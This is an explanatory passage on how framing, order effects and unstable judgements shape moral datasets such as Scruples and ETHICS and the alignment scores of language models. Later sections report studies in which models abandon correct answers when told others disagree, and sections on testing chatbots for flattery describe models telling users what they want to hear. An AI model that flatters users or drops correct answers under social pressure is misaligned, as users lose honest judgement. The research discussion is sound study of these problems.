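In a within-subject experiment, where each participant judges both versions, half should see version A first and half version B. This counterbalancing stops fatigue, practice or a news story between the sessions from raising the average for only one version. It works fully only if judging A first affects judgements of B as much as judging B first affects judgements of A.

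Counterbalancing can distort the difference between two cases when order affects them unequally. In Wiegmann and Waldmann's trolley experiment, approval averaged 4.40 for the switch and 2.40 for the footbridge among people who judged that case first, a gap of 2.00 points. Averaging over both orders shrinks the gap to 1.53, because coming second lowers approval of the switch but not of the footbridge. Researchers can check for this by analysing only each participant's first judgement, which makes the comparison between-subjects. This discards half the data but removes the influence of the earlier case.

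An experiment with 50 items cannot include every possible order, so the practical substitute is to randomise the order. A fixed order can also be sensible, for example in a study of how stable people's judgements are, where changing the order between sessions could alter people's answers and be mistaken for a change of mind.

### Before and after a display

To measure the effect of a vote tally, researchers can ask for judgements before and after showing it and add a control group, as Chen and colleagues did with their Reddit display. The effect is then

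(change in the group that saw the tally) − (change in the control group)

Kim, Theriault and colleagues (2022) applied the same logic to moral judgements made before and after people received new information. They included control versions, and their statistical model had a term for how much the change over time depended on the condition.

A common mistake is to test each group's change separately. Suppose support for "wrong" rises by a significant 6 points among people who saw the tally and by a non-significant 4 points in the control group. This doesn't show that the tally works, because its estimated effect is only 2 points, the difference between the two increases. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials*, a review of nutrition research, makes this point about diets and recommends comparing the groups directly.

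On a live site, researchers often have no control group, only votes from before and after a change. Suppose 60% of voters answer "wrong" in the 12 hours before a site starts displaying tallies, and 66% in the 12 hours after. If the share answering "wrong" was already rising by half a point an hour, that trend alone would produce the whole difference. The later voters may also be different people, as they were after the verdicts on r/AmItheAsshole.

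Threads that had no change at that moment can serve as a comparison, if they were following the same trend. Displaying the tally on a random half of new threads is better still. Muchnik and colleagues similarly raised or lowered comment ratings at random, so their results are stronger evidence of herding than a comparison over time would be. Visitors would still choose whether to vote, so researchers would learn how the display changes the votes a site collects, but not necessarily how it changes anyone's opinion.

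### How many answers it takes

An experiment's power is the chance that it will find a significant effect when the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two equal groups and the usual 5% threshold, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here 1.96 is the number of standard errors a difference must exceed to count as significant, and 0.84 is the extra margin that gives it an 80% chance of doing so. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Yes-or-no answers require more people than ratings because they do not record how strongly anyone leans. The last column assumes that opinion is evenly divided under the first wording.

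| True effect | People per group, ratings | People per group, yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.50 | 63 | 100 |
| d = 0.22 | 324 | 510 |

The studies that McDonald and colleagues pooled averaged about 178 participants per effect measured. With 89 people in each group, an experiment has a 92% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.50 but only a 31% chance of detecting one of d = 0.22. At that sample size, the observed d must be at least 0.29 to reach significance, so if the true effect is 0.22, every significant result will exaggerate it. This helps explain how a published average could be too high.

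Within-subject experiments need fewer people when each person's two answers are strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.66, an experiment can detect an effect size of 0.22 with about 110 people who each judge both versions, compared with 648 people split into two separate groups. With a correlation of 0.2, as in Landy's two formats, the within-subject experiment needs about 260 people.

Moral datasets commonly have three to five labels per item. Even with five ratings under each of two wordings, a researcher would have roughly a one in ten chance of detecting an effect of 0.50 on that item. The chance of detecting an effect of 0.22 would be about 6%, barely above the 5% false alarm rate. Finding no effect when testing items one at a time is therefore almost no evidence that wording doesn't matter.

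### Pooling across items

The solution is to estimate the effect across many items at once. Each item needs two versions, and software chooses at random which version each worker sees, so that every item collects labels under both and every worker sees some of each. The researcher then fits a mixed-effects model:

answer = baseline + b × version + item + item's own shift + annotator + noise

Here "version" is 0 for one wording and 1 for the other, so b is the average effect of the wording. The item and annotator terms account for differences in how bad the acts are and how harsh the annotators are. The item's own shift lets the effect of the wording vary between items. The model treats these three terms as draws from bell curves and estimates the width of each curve rather than thousands of separate numbers. For yes-or-no labels, the left-hand side becomes the log odds of answering "wrong".

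Suppose the answers to an item have a standard deviation of 1, and the wording's true effect varies between items as much as it did between McDonald and colleagues' experiments, with a variance of 0.10. By a rough calculation, about 146 items with five ratings each would give an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.22. These 730 ratings are only slightly more than a single-item experiment needs, and the result applies to items of that kind rather than to one story.

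The model is much less informative about individual items. With five ratings, the observed effect on one item has a sampling variance of about 0.8, eight times the variance of the true effects. The model therefore keeps only about a ninth of each item's observed departure from the average. An item with an observed effect of 1.5 gets an estimate of about 0.36, because most of the difference between its observed effect and the average is probably due to chance.

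If the wording pushes some items towards "wrong" and others away from it, the average shift b could be zero even though the wording changes many verdicts. Researchers should therefore report the spread of the item shifts as well as b.

### How often people change their answers anyway

Moral judgements change more over a week than many people would expect. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 Prolific users the same six dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart. For each dilemma, participants rated whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five, from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"). The researchers changed the characters' names between sessions to make the dilemmas look less familiar, but kept each participant's dilemmas in the same order.

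Participants gave a different rating 49% of the time. In 14% of cases they crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the other way, moving an average of 3.6 points. This rate ranged from 8% for a dilemma about a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs to 20% for one about poisonous gas. In another 11% of cases the rating moved onto or off the midpoint, so about a quarter of the labels would have changed in a dataset that recorded "should", "should not" or "neither". Just over half the participants reversed at least one of their six judgements.

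Inattention does not easily explain this, because the researchers excluded everyone who failed an attention check. Reflection does not seem to explain most of it either. When 241 of the participants judged the dilemmas a third time, those who had reversed a judgement had about five times the odds of reversing it again, which would be surprising if they had settled on a new view after reflection. Only 16% said they had changed their mind after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it.

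In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren found that judgements of dilemmas about killing were similar in stability to answers on two questionnaires about general moral attitudes. This suggests that such dilemmas are not unusually hard to judge consistently.

### Choosing between the same patients again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated the questions many more times. Their participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients' features and swapped the patients between left and right, partly to make the repeats harder to recognise.

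They measured each person's response stability for each repeated pair:

response stability = times the person chose their more frequent answer ÷ times they saw the pair

Stability was about 99% or higher when one patient had the clearly stronger claim. For controversial pairs, people changed their answers around 10–18% of the time according to the abstract, but 10–14% of the time in the published results for individual pairs. In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependant. The second would gain 20 years and could work longer hours afterwards, but was obese and had waited only three years. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time, and their average stability was 86%.

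These percentages understate how often two surveys would disagree. Someone who chooses the first patient in 17 out of 20 presentations has a stability of 85%, but two of her answers picked at random will differ 27% of the time. In the larger of Boerstler's two studies, two answers from the same participant to a controversial pair would differ about one time in five, after allowing for variation between participants. The comparable figure from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong is 14%.

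Low response stability scores can also be misleading. The minimum possible score is 50%, and someone who answered by tossing a coin would average about 59% over 20 presentations, because one answer nearly always comes up more often than the other.

Close calls seem to cause much of the instability that Boerstler and colleagues observed, although the study did not manipulate difficulty and so cannot prove it. Participants' choices were less stable when the weights estimated from their answers gave the two patients similar scores. The researchers found no sign that rushing caused the instability. For the three controversial pairs in the larger study, participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For the pair described above, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual choice.

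The two earlier studies recruited 30 and 82 people, but only 19 and 52 answered enough questions to be included. Keswani and colleagues repeated the design with 1,410 recruits and analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. Their range of 6–20% confirms that the earlier result was not peculiar to a few dozen people. In both projects, the people who stayed were probably more conscientious than those who left, so an ordinary crowd's answers might be even less stable.

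### When the weights change too

People may answer the six repeated pairs consistently and still change how they weigh waiting time, past crimes or dependants. To look for this, Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's 60 answers from each session. They then applied two sessions' models to 10,000 random pairs of patients and calculated

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

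Model stability is 1 if two models always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. If they agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, it is 0.6. Scores fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew, which suggests that people's priorities drifted.

Some of the disagreement comes from the models, however, because they learn someone's priorities from only 60 answers. Boerstler and colleagues checked this by simulating a decision-maker who always followed the same rule. Models trained on different sessions of its answers agreed on about 88% of pairs, compared with about 80% for models of a real person's sessions. This suggests that more than half of the apparent change in people's decision-making was an artefact of limited data, though real people's rules may be harder to learn than the simulated one.

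Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that models of two different people agreed on about 74% of pairs, almost as often as two models of the same person. But they trained the models for different people on all of each person's sessions, and the models for the same person on only one session each. With equal amounts of data, the gap between the two agreement rates would probably be wider.

People with unstable answers were harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median on both measures, which left 147 people who were stable on both and 153 who were unstable on both. Neural networks trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The difference was only 5 points for GPT-2, a small language model trained on everyone's answers together, but it made more errors than the individual networks for all groups.

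Some of this extra error is unavoidable. If a woman departs from her usual answer 15% of the time for no discernible reason, a model that always predicts her usual answer will still be wrong 15% of the time. Other errors may come from real changes in her views. Her choices alone are not enough to tell the two apart, and the difference matters when deciding whether a model should follow her earlier or later judgements.

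Giving a model data on how stable people are does not help much. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) added a measure of each participant's stability to models trained on kidney choices from the same research group. Accuracy rose in some comparisons and fell in others, always by less than one percentage point.

The repeated surveys also help to interpret experiments that lacked a control group. Only 3.2% of people in Chen's control group changed their verdict within minutes, whereas 14% of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's judgements reversed after a week. About a third of Tamura and colleagues' participants reversed their trolley judgements after reading ChatGPT's counterarguments. If they answered again straight away, the counterarguments may have caused most of those reversals. Bocian's students judged the scenes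 about two weeks apart, so ordinary instability could account for a considerable part of their 43%.

### Where a shared frame disappears

Researchers who have only a finished dataset often try to separate good labels from bad by analysing disagreement. Chew and colleagues do this carefully, with a model that attributes labelling error to the item's difficulty, the annotator's lasting habits and the situation. They tested it on 500 pairs of sentences, for which four annotators had judged whether one sentence followed from the other, and counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus. A typical label had an 18% chance of being an error. The model estimated that this rose to 32% for an item one standard deviation harder than average, 23% for an annotator one standard deviation more error-prone, and 22% in a round of labelling one standard deviation worse.

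The annotators also reviewed their own labels two months later. When Chew and colleagues counted a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, differences between items almost vanished and differences between annotators became large. How much error the model attributes to items and how much to annotators therefore depends on how errors are defined. Four annotators are also too few to establish how much annotators vary in general.

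Neither definition can detect a frame that all annotators share. Suppose everyone reads the version of the diary story that pushes them towards "wrong" by d = 0.50. The label then comes from

leaning = true value + shared frame + item difficulty + annotator's habits + situation

Subtracting one annotator's leaning from another's removes the first three terms, which are the same for both, so disagreement between annotators does not reflect the frame's effect. Averaging over annotators keeps that effect but adds it to the item's true value and difficulty, and no calculation can separate the three. If the frame shifts every item equally, its effect becomes part of the model's baseline.

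A push toward "wrong" may even improve measured quality, because annotators agree more often. Without the push, half of them answer "wrong" and any two agree 50% of the time. With it, 69% answer "wrong" and any two agree 57% of the time. The consensus becomes "wrong", and the 31% who resist the push are treated as mistaken. Asking annotators to review their labels two months later would not help if they read the same version again.

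Chew and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model the effects of instructions, task design or item order, and suggest adding some of them in future work. That requires data in which these things vary. If some annotators read one ending of the diary story and some the other, the model can include a term for the version and estimate its effect, as in the pooled experiment. It can estimate differences only between versions that annotators were shown. If every version of a kidney survey requires a choice between two patients, its labels can't show how many people would rather have flipped a coin.

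## How the shifts enter moral datasets and models' alignment scores

The simplest alignment score is the share of cases where a model's answer matches the reference label. The score therefore depends on the labels as much as on the model, and many of these labels come from a few 2020 and 2021 text datasets.

For *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) collected 32,766 stories and 626,714 judgements from r/AmItheAsshole, and had crowd workers compare 10,000 pairs of short actions. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. *Social Chemistry 101* (2020) introduced "rules of thumb", short sentences about what people should or should not do. Workers later wrote the Moral Stories dataset around those rules. The Commonsense Norm Bank merges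 several such sources, and *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi, a question-answering system trained on the bank.

These datasets are old but still in use. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) used 400 Social Chemistry rules, and a June 2026 study took its moral questions from ETHICS.

| Dataset | What people did | Possible answers | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
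| Scruples, stories | Replied to a Reddit post, with other comments visible | Author, other person, everybody or nobody is wrong; more information needed | Median of 8 per story |
| Scruples, pairs | Picked the less ethical of two short actions | First or second | 5 workers, or 10 for test items |
| ETHICS, short stories | Wrote one clearly wrong act and one that was not; others relabelled them | Clearly wrong or not | Several workers, with low-agreement items dropped |
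| ETHICS, long stories | Voted on a Reddit post | Poster in the wrong or not | At least 100 votes, 95% in agreement |
| Social Chemistry 101 | Wrote rules for everyday situations | Free text, such as "It is okay" and an action | 50 for each of 400 rules |
| Moral Stories | Wrote a moral and an immoral act to fit a given rule | Moral or immoral | The writer supplies the label |
| Commonsense Norm Bank | Nothing new, since it merges other datasets | Positive or negative | As in the sources |

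The table shows where a frame could have entered, which is not the same as showing that it changed the labels.

### Where a frame could enter

In the Scruples stories, the person being judged is also the narrator. In one part of the data, 54.4% of individual judgements blamed the other person and 29.8% blamed the narrator. These counts could mean that most narrators were innocent or that they told their stories persuasively.

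Lourie and colleagues counted only comments that replied directly to the post, partly to make the judgements more independent. They also recovered each post's original text, because posters sometimes edit a story in response to comments. These precautions are sensible, but neither rules out herding among people who had read earlier replies.

For any one story, noise is a larger problem than a tendency to believe the narrator, because eight judgements on an evenly divided case have a typical error of about 18 percentage points. Across the whole dataset, that tendency would matter more.

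Lourie and colleagues also estimated the best score that any model could reach on their data. A predictor that knew exactly how likely a commenter was to choose each label for each story would still miss some labels, because commenters disagree. It would score 0.71 on F1 averaged over the five labels, compared with about 0.30 for the best models they tested. This ceiling is useful, but it doesn't correct for how the forum presents cases. A model that reached 0.71 would predict the judgements on r/AmItheAsshole as well as possible, including any effects of herding there.

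The pairs of actions have a different weakness, because software cut each action out of a post's title and workers judged a short phrase that the poster had chosen. One story is titled "Closing the door in a salespersons face?", which sounds rude. The full text explains that the poster already had insurance and said "Sorry, not interested" before closing the door, and all seven recorded judgements blamed the salesperson. A worker who saw only the title might well judge differently, but partly because the title leaves out these facts.

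Some verbs in the titles nearly state a verdict. Actions described as "ruining" something were judged the less ethical of the pair in 92 of 110 comparisons, and those described as "lying" in 132 of 180. People who ruin things have often behaved badly, so these counts do not isolate the effect of the wording. An experiment could isolate it by giving some workers "ruining my sister's party by leaving early" and others "leaving my sister's party early, which ruined it for her".

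Lourie and colleagues also used software to vet workers, rating their reliability by how far they agreed with one another. This is a good way to catch random clicking, but it would also give a low rating to someone who resisted a loaded phrase that swayed everyone else.

To keep contested cases out of ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues told writers to avoid divisive topics such as mercy killing, and dropped items on which other workers disagreed. The labels should therefore be hard to overturn. If 95% of people agree on a case, a shift of d = 0.22 against the majority lowers agreement to 92%, and a shift of d = 0.50 lowers it to 87%.

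But the same small shift can decide whether a case gets into the dataset. A long story qualifies if 95% of voters agree on it, but not if 92% do. Herding could also raise a story to the threshold. If a third of voters join the leading side, 92.5% agreement among independent voters will appear as 95% overall. Presentation probably affects which cases ETHICS includes more than how they are labelled.

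Annotators in India agreed with 93.9% of the labels in the everyday-morality test set of ETHICS, which suggests that judgements differ little between the populations compared. They presumably read the same texts as the original annotators, so their agreement doesn't show whether different wording would change the labels. The label "not wrong" includes acts that are merely doubtful, because the task is to say whether the narrator *clearly should not* have done something.

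In Social Chemistry, the annotators wrote the frames. Each rule joins a judgement ("It is okay") to an action. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) reports that many situations had only a few rules, and that most of these had rules supporting only one side. The researchers added the other side by replacing the judgement words with their opposites. Without such additions, one-sided rules suggest an answer to a person or model that reads them with the situation.

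In Moral Stories, writers started from a rule and wrote acts to fit the labels, so each label existed before any reader had judged the story.

The datasets also overlap. About 30,000 Social Chemistry situations come from r/AmItheAsshole, Moral Stories takes its rules from Social Chemistry, and the Norm Bank draws on both. Scruples and the long stories in ETHICS come from Reddit as well. A habit of one forum could therefore raise or lower a model's scores on several of these datasets together, so good scores on all five are not independent results.

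### Five screen layouts, five models

The best direct evidence that a collection method passes into models is still the 2022 tweet-labelling experiment by Kern and colleagues, which concerns hate speech and offensive language rather than right and wrong. These are the label rates for all five of its layouts:

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
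| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the labels from each layout. Each layout had three labels per tweet, with 2,250 tweets for training and 750 for testing. They repeated the training ten times to average out random variation.

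Agreement between pairs of models' predictions, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), ranged from 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech and from 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language. The models differed less in accuracy. For hate speech, their balanced accuracy (the average of a model's accuracy on hateful and on other tweets) ranged from 68.1% to 70.4% against the pooled labels from all five layouts.

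Some of the disagreement between models must be due to chance. Each layout had its own annotators, so even two runs of the *same* layout would have produced slightly different labels and models. Kern and colleagues did not include such a repeat, so although the effect of layout on the labels is well established, its effect on the models' predictions is likely but of uncertain size.

No model consistently did best on test labels collected with the same layout as its training labels. The test labels often affected scores more than the training labels did, especially on a measure of how well a model ranks hateful tweets above others. A developer who tested one model on labels from a single-screen task and another on labels from a two-screen task could easily mistake an effect of the layout for a difference between the models.

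It is unclear why the layouts differed. On the single screen, the hate speech button came first. Annotators could tick both boxes, but some may have ticked one and moved on. Kern and colleagues say they should have added a sixth layout with the buttons reversed. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The two-screen layouts in the table differ in the same direction, though by much less.

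### Small edits to finished stories

A contrast set is a group of slightly edited test cases used to check whether a model's answers change when they should and stay the same otherwise. In *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, Fitzgerald (2024) edited the first 333 entries of Moral Stories into a contrast set and gave them to a small language model that labelled 99.6% of the original test stories correctly.

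Some of Fitzgerald's edits changed the wording but, as far as possible, not the act. He checked whether two people in court could use both phrases for the same event. Accuracy fell to 77% when an edit stated the wrong verdict outright, as in "Sam behaves morally by shooting the man who took his parking space", and to 59% when it only hinted at a verdict. For example, one hint changes "throwing away children's clothes" to "throwing away clothes that could have gone to impoverished children".

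His largest drop, to 52%, came from edits that changed the facts and therefore the correct label, such as turning the cigarettes that a child hands out at school into candy cigarettes. The model often missed the difference, which is a failure to notice relevant facts rather than oversensitivity to framing. Changing names or genders made no difference.

The 59% is also hard to interpret, because Fitzgerald did not ask readers to judge the edited stories. He acknowledges that even a person might label some of them differently, and the phrase about impoverished children arguably adds a fact. If people's verdicts also changed, the model would be marked wrong under the old labels despite agreeing with people.

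Hendrycks and colleagues noticed something similar in a model they had trained to score how pleasant situations are. It gave "My cup is half full" a score of 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" a score of −1.7. The same model rated winning $100,000 above winning $101,000, so small gaps in its scores don't mean much.

### How a score moves while the model stays the same

Suppose a team collects labels for ten everyday cases using two different wordings, and takes the majority answer as the label for each case. The second wording shifts answers towards "wrong" by d = 0.22, the corrected average for valence framing. A model has already judged all ten cases, and its answers do not change.

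| Case | "Wrong", first wording | "Wrong", second wording | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining a colleague's party | 10% | 14% | Not wrong |
| Leaving a date early | 20% | 27% | Not wrong |
| Selling an unwanted gift | 30% | 38% | Not wrong |
| Skipping a cousin's wedding | 42% | 51% | Wrong |
| Telling a friend's secret to her doctor | 45% | 54% | Wrong |
| Reading a daughter's diary | 48% | 57% | Wrong |
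| Calling the police about a noisy neighbour | 55% | 63% | Wrong |
| Withdrawing a promised loan | 62% | 70% | Wrong |
| Lying on a job application | 80% | 86% | Not wrong |
| Leaving a dog in a hot car | 92% | 95% | Wrong |

The model matches six of the ten labels under the first wording and nine under the second, because the majority judgements on the wedding, the secret and the diary change to agree with the model's. Its score rises from 60% to 90%, although no case moved by more than 9 points.

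A rival model that gave the same answers except on those three cases would fall from 90% to 60%. The team's choice of wording would decide which model looked better aligned.

In general,

change in score = (labels that flip towards the model's answers − labels that flip away from them) ÷ number of items

A score can therefore stay level while many labels change, if the flips cancel out, so an unchanged score doesn't prove that the wording had no effect. But when workers have seen a model's suggestions, nearly all the flips are towards those suggestions, which is why that model's score rises so much.

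The example exaggerates the danger for a dataset like ETHICS, since half of the example's cases lie between 40% and 65%. With only clear-cut cases, the same shift would flip no labels. For contested cases, Lourie and colleagues recommend comparing the model's predicted percentages with the crowd's, instead of comparing single labels. This makes the score change less abruptly. A model that predicted every percentage in the first column exactly would be off by an average of 7 points in the second. That error is close to the amount by which opinion moved, whereas the jump from 60% to 90% mostly reflects how many cases lie near the middle.

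### When the models' own answers change

The way a researcher presents a case to a model can also change the model's answer, so an alignment score depends on both the presentation that people saw and the one that the model received.

Omission bias is a preference for harm caused by inaction over equal harm caused by action. A yes–no bias makes a decision depend on which option the question assigns to "yes" and which to "no". Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that language models show amplified forms of such biases in moral decisions, and that yes–no framing can flip those decisions. For example, a model that leans towards "no" might answer no to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" If a dataset contains only the first question and most people answered no, this bias raises the model's alignment score.

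The largest recent test with everyday conflicts is van Nuenen and Sachdeva's *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026). They took 2,939 r/AmItheAsshole posts from the first three months of 2025 and had a language model rewrite them in eleven ways. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5) then gave about 129,000 verdicts on the rewritten posts. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict.

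| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three runs not all identical) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or one sentence | 7.5% |
| An added cue, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| The story retold without the forum's language | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the task | 22.5% |
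| Free-form advice instead of a fixed set of verdicts | 55.0% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that trivial edits change verdicts no more often than random variation does. But the two figures are not quite comparable. The 8.3% counts any disagreement among three runs of the unchanged text, while the 7.5% comes from comparing one new verdict with the usual one. A single new run of the unchanged text would differ from the usual verdict less than 8.3% of the time, so trivial edits may have a slight effect.

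Their own breakdown suggests that most of the 24.3% arose without the change in point of view to which they mainly attribute it. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, but retelling it in the *first* person, as in the original posts, still changed 21.3%. The first-person version changed the vocabulary, replacing "Am I the asshole?" with "Am I at fault?" The models may have responded to text that no longer read like a Reddit post, or to a question with a slightly different meaning, since a person can be at fault without being an asshole.

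When the narrator added that other people had blamed them, the share of verdicts against the narrator rose by 4.3 points. More surprisingly, the share also rose, by 1.9 points, when the narrator added "I don't think I did anything wrong here" or similar. A model that simply agreed with the user would have blamed the narrator less often.

The last three rows come from a smaller sample with equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. Most verdicts on the forum blame the other person, and those were the most stable, so the sample contains a larger share of fragile cases than the full set of posts. This inflates its percentages compared with the rows above. The 55% is also uncertain because the researchers used another model to turn free-form advice into verdicts, and two people who did the same job agreed on only 66% of the responses. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the format of the task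 matters more than anything else they varied. That is probably true of the change to free-form advice, but less clear for the other two formats.

Four models that reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts between formats. Similarly, the philosophers' order effects were no smaller when they had to stop and reflect. All the models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for newer ones.

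### What models do when told that others disagree

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, directly tested social cues on nine models, from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o. They gave the models 2,000 items from ETHICS and 1,000 factual questions, each with two possible answers. Before some questions, they added a note about what other people thought. The strongest notes claimed a near-unanimous consensus or the backing of leading experts, but gave no reasons. They collected 972,000 responses to questions with such notes.

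They then measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the note favoured the wrong one (the harmful rate) and how often it gave up a wrong answer when the note favoured the right one (the helpful rate).

| Strong notes | Gave up a correct answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 31.8% | 40.2% |
| Moral questions | 37.1% | 36.8% |

On factual questions, models were more likely to accept a correction than to be misled. On moral questions the two rates were nearly equal, which Kim and Flanigan call direction-blind compliance. They argue that models have a stable reference point for facts but not for morality.

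The rates in the two moral columns may be similar only because the models matched the labels by chance. Without any note, the models matched the moral labels 50.3% of the time, no better than a coin toss. In both columns, the note contradicts the model's first answer, and the columns differ only in whether that answer matched the label. If the matches were due to luck, both columns contain the same kind of case, so their rates must be about equal.

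The 50.3% is suspicious. ETHICS consists of cases chosen because people agree on them, and Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2020 that the much weaker GPT-3 got 73% of the dataset's everyday-morality test items right. Kim and Flanigan repeated their analysis on items where at least seven of the nine models gave the same answer. By their published counts, the models matched the labels on those items only 51% of the time. The models may share a preference for one option letter, which would make them agree with one another but match the labels about half the time, because the researchers put the right answer equally often under A and B. Or the researchers may have made an error when converting ETHICS to the new format. Either way, the experiment does not establish that models treat good and bad moral advice alike.

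How often the models changed their answers to match outside opinion is still informative, because it does not depend on the labels. GPT-4o abandoned a moral answer about 14% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini about 65%. The average across models rose from 37% to 51% when the prompt asked for a sentence or two of reasoning first, and fell to about 17% when the prompt told models not to conform to outside opinion. Scores on cases that come with vote counts or expert opinions will therefore partly reflect differences in how readily models conform.

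### Matching people in one frame and not in another

A model can agree perfectly with people under one wording and badly under another. Let h be the percentage of people who choose an option and m the percentage of the model's answers that do so, with 1 and 2 for the two wordings. Then

m₂ − h₂ = (m₁ − h₁) + (model's shift − people's shift)

The gap under the second wording equals the gap under the first plus any difference in how far the two moved. Testing with only the first wording measures the first gap but not that difference.

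The original disease problem, with its 72% for the certain programme under "saved" and 22% under "die", shows how large the second part can be. Three imaginary models would compare with the students like this:

| Model chooses the certain programme | Gap, "saved" | Gap, "die" |
|---|---|---|
| 72% under both wordings | 0 | 50 points |
| 47% under both wordings | 25 points | 25 points |
| 72% and 22% | 0 | 0 |

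The model in the first row looks perfectly aligned when tested only with "saved". The model in the second row matches people under neither wording, but it equals their average across the two, so pooling the data before comparing would also show a perfect match. The model in the third row has the best alignment score because it reproduces the students' inconsistency.

Researchers can separate the two parts by giving people and the model the same pair of wordings, then reporting the gap between people and the model under each wording and the difference between their shifts. Neither Fitzgerald nor van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave their edited stories to people. Their results are good evidence that models' answers depend on presentation, but can't show whether the models are more or less sensitive to it than people.

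Rates of changed verdicts are also a poor basis for comparison with the human studies. About 14% of people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas crossed the midpoint of the scale after a week, with no meaningful change in the text. One model changed 24% of its verdicts after a rewrite, but it was choosing among five labels instead of two sides of a scale, and there was no week between its answers in which the first could be forgotten.

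### Reddit verdicts as a test of flattery

Researchers worry that chatbots tell users what they want to hear. One way to test for this is to give a chatbot posts whose authors Reddit users have blamed and count how often it clears the author. Under this test, every disagreement with the Reddit users counts as flattery.

Some of the measured flattery will be honest disagreement. Suppose Reddit blamed 100 posters, but 15 of those verdicts resulted from early votes and herding, and independent readers would have cleared those 15 people. A chatbot that judged exactly as independent readers do would also clear them and receive a flattery score of 15%, while one that had learned to imitate the forum would score zero.

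A test based on Reddit verdicts can also miss flattery, because commenters and chatbots both have only the narrator's account. If a narrator leaves out an insult they made and both believe the story, the chatbot agrees with the commenters, and the test excludes the post because the commenters cleared its author.

An ordinary alignment score based on the same source of labels can reward flattery. In the Scruples data, 54.4% of judgements blamed only the other person and 8.9% blamed nobody. A chatbot that told every poster they had done nothing wrong would agree with 63% of the judgements on whether the poster was at fault.

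The format of the question also affects how often models blame the narrator. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's smaller sample, models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases when they had to give a verdict first, and in 9.2% when they gave free-form advice. Part of the drop came from responses that reached no verdict, which made up 21% of the free-form answers to the unedited posts. Two studies of flattery could therefore report very different rates for the same models and Reddit posts because one asked for a verdict and the other for advice.

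Cheng and colleagues (2025) used a test that relies less on the forum's opinion. They presented models with opposing sides of the same conflicts from r/AmItheAsshole, and in nearly half the cases the models affirmed both. A model that sided with whoever was telling the story would also do this, and the test can detect it without Reddit's verdicts. Conflicts in which nobody was to blame need care, because affirming both sides is then the right answer.

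## Which judgement should count, and how to recover it

A team that gets different verdicts from two wordings of the same question has to decide which to record. If one is a mistake, the team should try to find out which. But if people had no settled view before they read the question, there may be no correct label. Philosophers have debated a similar problem for about two decades, because framing effects seem to threaten the idea that people can simply see that some acts are wrong.

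### Is a framed judgement a mistake?

Moral intuitionists hold that people can be justified in some moral beliefs without inferring them from other beliefs. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a co-author of the meta-analysis of valence framing, argues against this in five steps, which Demaree-Cotton sets out:

1. If we form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and we ought to know this, we are not justified in holding them without independent support.
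2. If framing affects our moral intuitions, they are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Framing affects our moral intuitions in many circumstances.
4. We ought to know that it does.
5. In those circumstances, therefore, our moral intuitions need independent support.

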